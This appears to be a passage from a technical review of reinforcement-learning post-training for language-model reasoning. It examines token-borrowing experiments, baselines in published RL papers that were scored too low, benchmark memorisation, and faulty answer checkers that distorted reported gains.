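Training models to match the power distribution more faithfully gave the best scores of any method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, but the base version collapsed into very short answers. The closer match helped only when the model already had a strong prior over answer length.

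### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in an answer the RL gain arises. They sampled each token from Qwen3-4B-Base unless it and its RL-trained version disagreed on the most probable next token, in which case they used the RL-trained model's choice.

Replacing about 4% of tokens raised AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL-trained model. This recovered 90.5% of RL's gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

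The RL-trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with the same word was enough to raise its accuracy to 13.2%, or 35% of RL's gain. The RL-trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted this word cut accuracy to 4.5%. When the base model began with "Alright" and then used its own top choice wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy was 14.7%, so most of the gain after the opening word depended on which token the RL-trained model chose.

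The procedure still depends on RL, because it runs both models at every step and needs the RL-trained model to choose the tokens. An early replacement also affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Average answer length rose from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

Changing only 4% of tokens still produces a large KL divergence. At each disagreement, the base model prefers a different token, so it gives the replacement a probability of at most one half. Always choosing the replacement therefore adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats each time. An average answer has about 249 replacements, so the total divergence from the base model's sampling policy is at least 172 nats. Best-of-N would need around $e^{173}$ samples to match that divergence, but only four samples from the base model and a perfect checker to match the accuracy.

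Most of that distance is probably unrelated to correctness. In a sample of successful answers, 75% of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. This is an example of the wasted divergence discussed earlier, and it makes equal KL an especially poor basis for comparing RL and best-of-N on long reasoning.

Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, the combined procedure solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. Some of RL's useful choices can therefore be kept without losing as much variety, although comparing by number of attempts leaves out the extra compute needed to run two models.

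### Gains measured from a score that was too low

All these comparisons depend on scoring the starting model properly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared RL papers and found that most had reported lower scores for their starting models than those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases, the RL-trained model scored lower than its starting model did when tested properly. Possible causes of the low starting scores included poor prompts, unsuitable sampling temperatures, short output limits and software that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format.

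One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, drew attention for reporting that even random rewards improved mathematics scores. It reported a score of about 49% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Chandak and colleagues cite a standardised score of 64.3%, and two other papers measured 63.6% and 64.8%. With 64.3% as the starting point, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to about 6, and the gain from correct rewards falls from 28.8 points to about 13.5.

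These corrected gains are rough, because the scores before and after training come from different test setups, and better testing could raise the trained model's score too. Testing both models the same way would fix this, but the papers had not released the trained models. The corrections therefore show that the original evidence is weak, but not that RL had no effect.

The same issue affects Karan and Du's results, because they scored the same starting model at 49.6%. With 64.3% as the baseline, power sampling's gain falls from 25.2 points to 10.5 and GRPO's from 28.9 to 14.2. GRPO's 3.7-point lead doesn't depend on the baseline. WebGPT's early gains from RL similarly shrank once its developers tuned the imitation model.

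The 64.3% figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which retested reasoning models under common conditions. It found that prompt format, sampling settings, random seeds and hardware could all change the results, especially on small benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and scores often moved by ten points or more between seeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard error of a single run is 7.3 points, which is larger than many of the gains RL papers report.

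Memorisation can also make a weak training signal look effective. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that random or incorrect rewards mostly improve Qwen2.5 on popular mathematics benchmarks and seldom help models such as Llama. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word and then solved it, while Llama-3.1-8B did neither. RL may simply make such a model recall memorised answers more often. Memorised answers could also raise a base model's pass@k, so results on newer problems and other model families deserve more weight.

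### When the checker is wrong

A checkable task provides a gold reward only if the checker works. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five kinds of reward and then graded the same saved answers with different scorers. An audit found that the code checker had never called HumanEval's test function or run the tests for another dataset, so it had rewarded programs that did not work. Fetanat withdrew the affected scores and dropped three models trained on its rewards.

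Checkers can also reject good answers. The prompts for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, omitted the function name used in the tests. Adding the name raised the untrained Qwen model's pass@128 from 12.5% to 79.4%. An RL run on the original prompts could have produced a large gain just by teaching the model the right names.

Two language models used as judges already scored the untrained model above 95% on code at pass@32, which left little room to measure improvement. Their estimates of the gain from training ranged from 0.24 to 1.43 points. For two runs that differed only in random seed, the estimated gains were 0.48 and 1.43 points with the weaker judge, and 0.71 points for both runs with the stronger one. This is too little evidence to establish that training improved the model's code.

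On mathematics, pass@32 rose by 28 to 33 points under all five scorers, and their results for the same trained model never differed by more than 1.1 points. The choice of scorer evidently mattered little, but the gain itself looks doubtful. The untrained model scored only 61% to 65% with 32 attempts on a mixture of GSM8K and MATH-500. Talwar and colleagues measured the same model at 73.1% on MATH-500 with one attempt, and GSM8K is easier. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also scored 95.2% with 32 attempts under Fetanat's stronger judge. A bad prompt or a short output limit would lower all five scores together, because the scorers graded the same answers. Generating new answers from the untrained model with a standard prompt would show how much of the gain is real.
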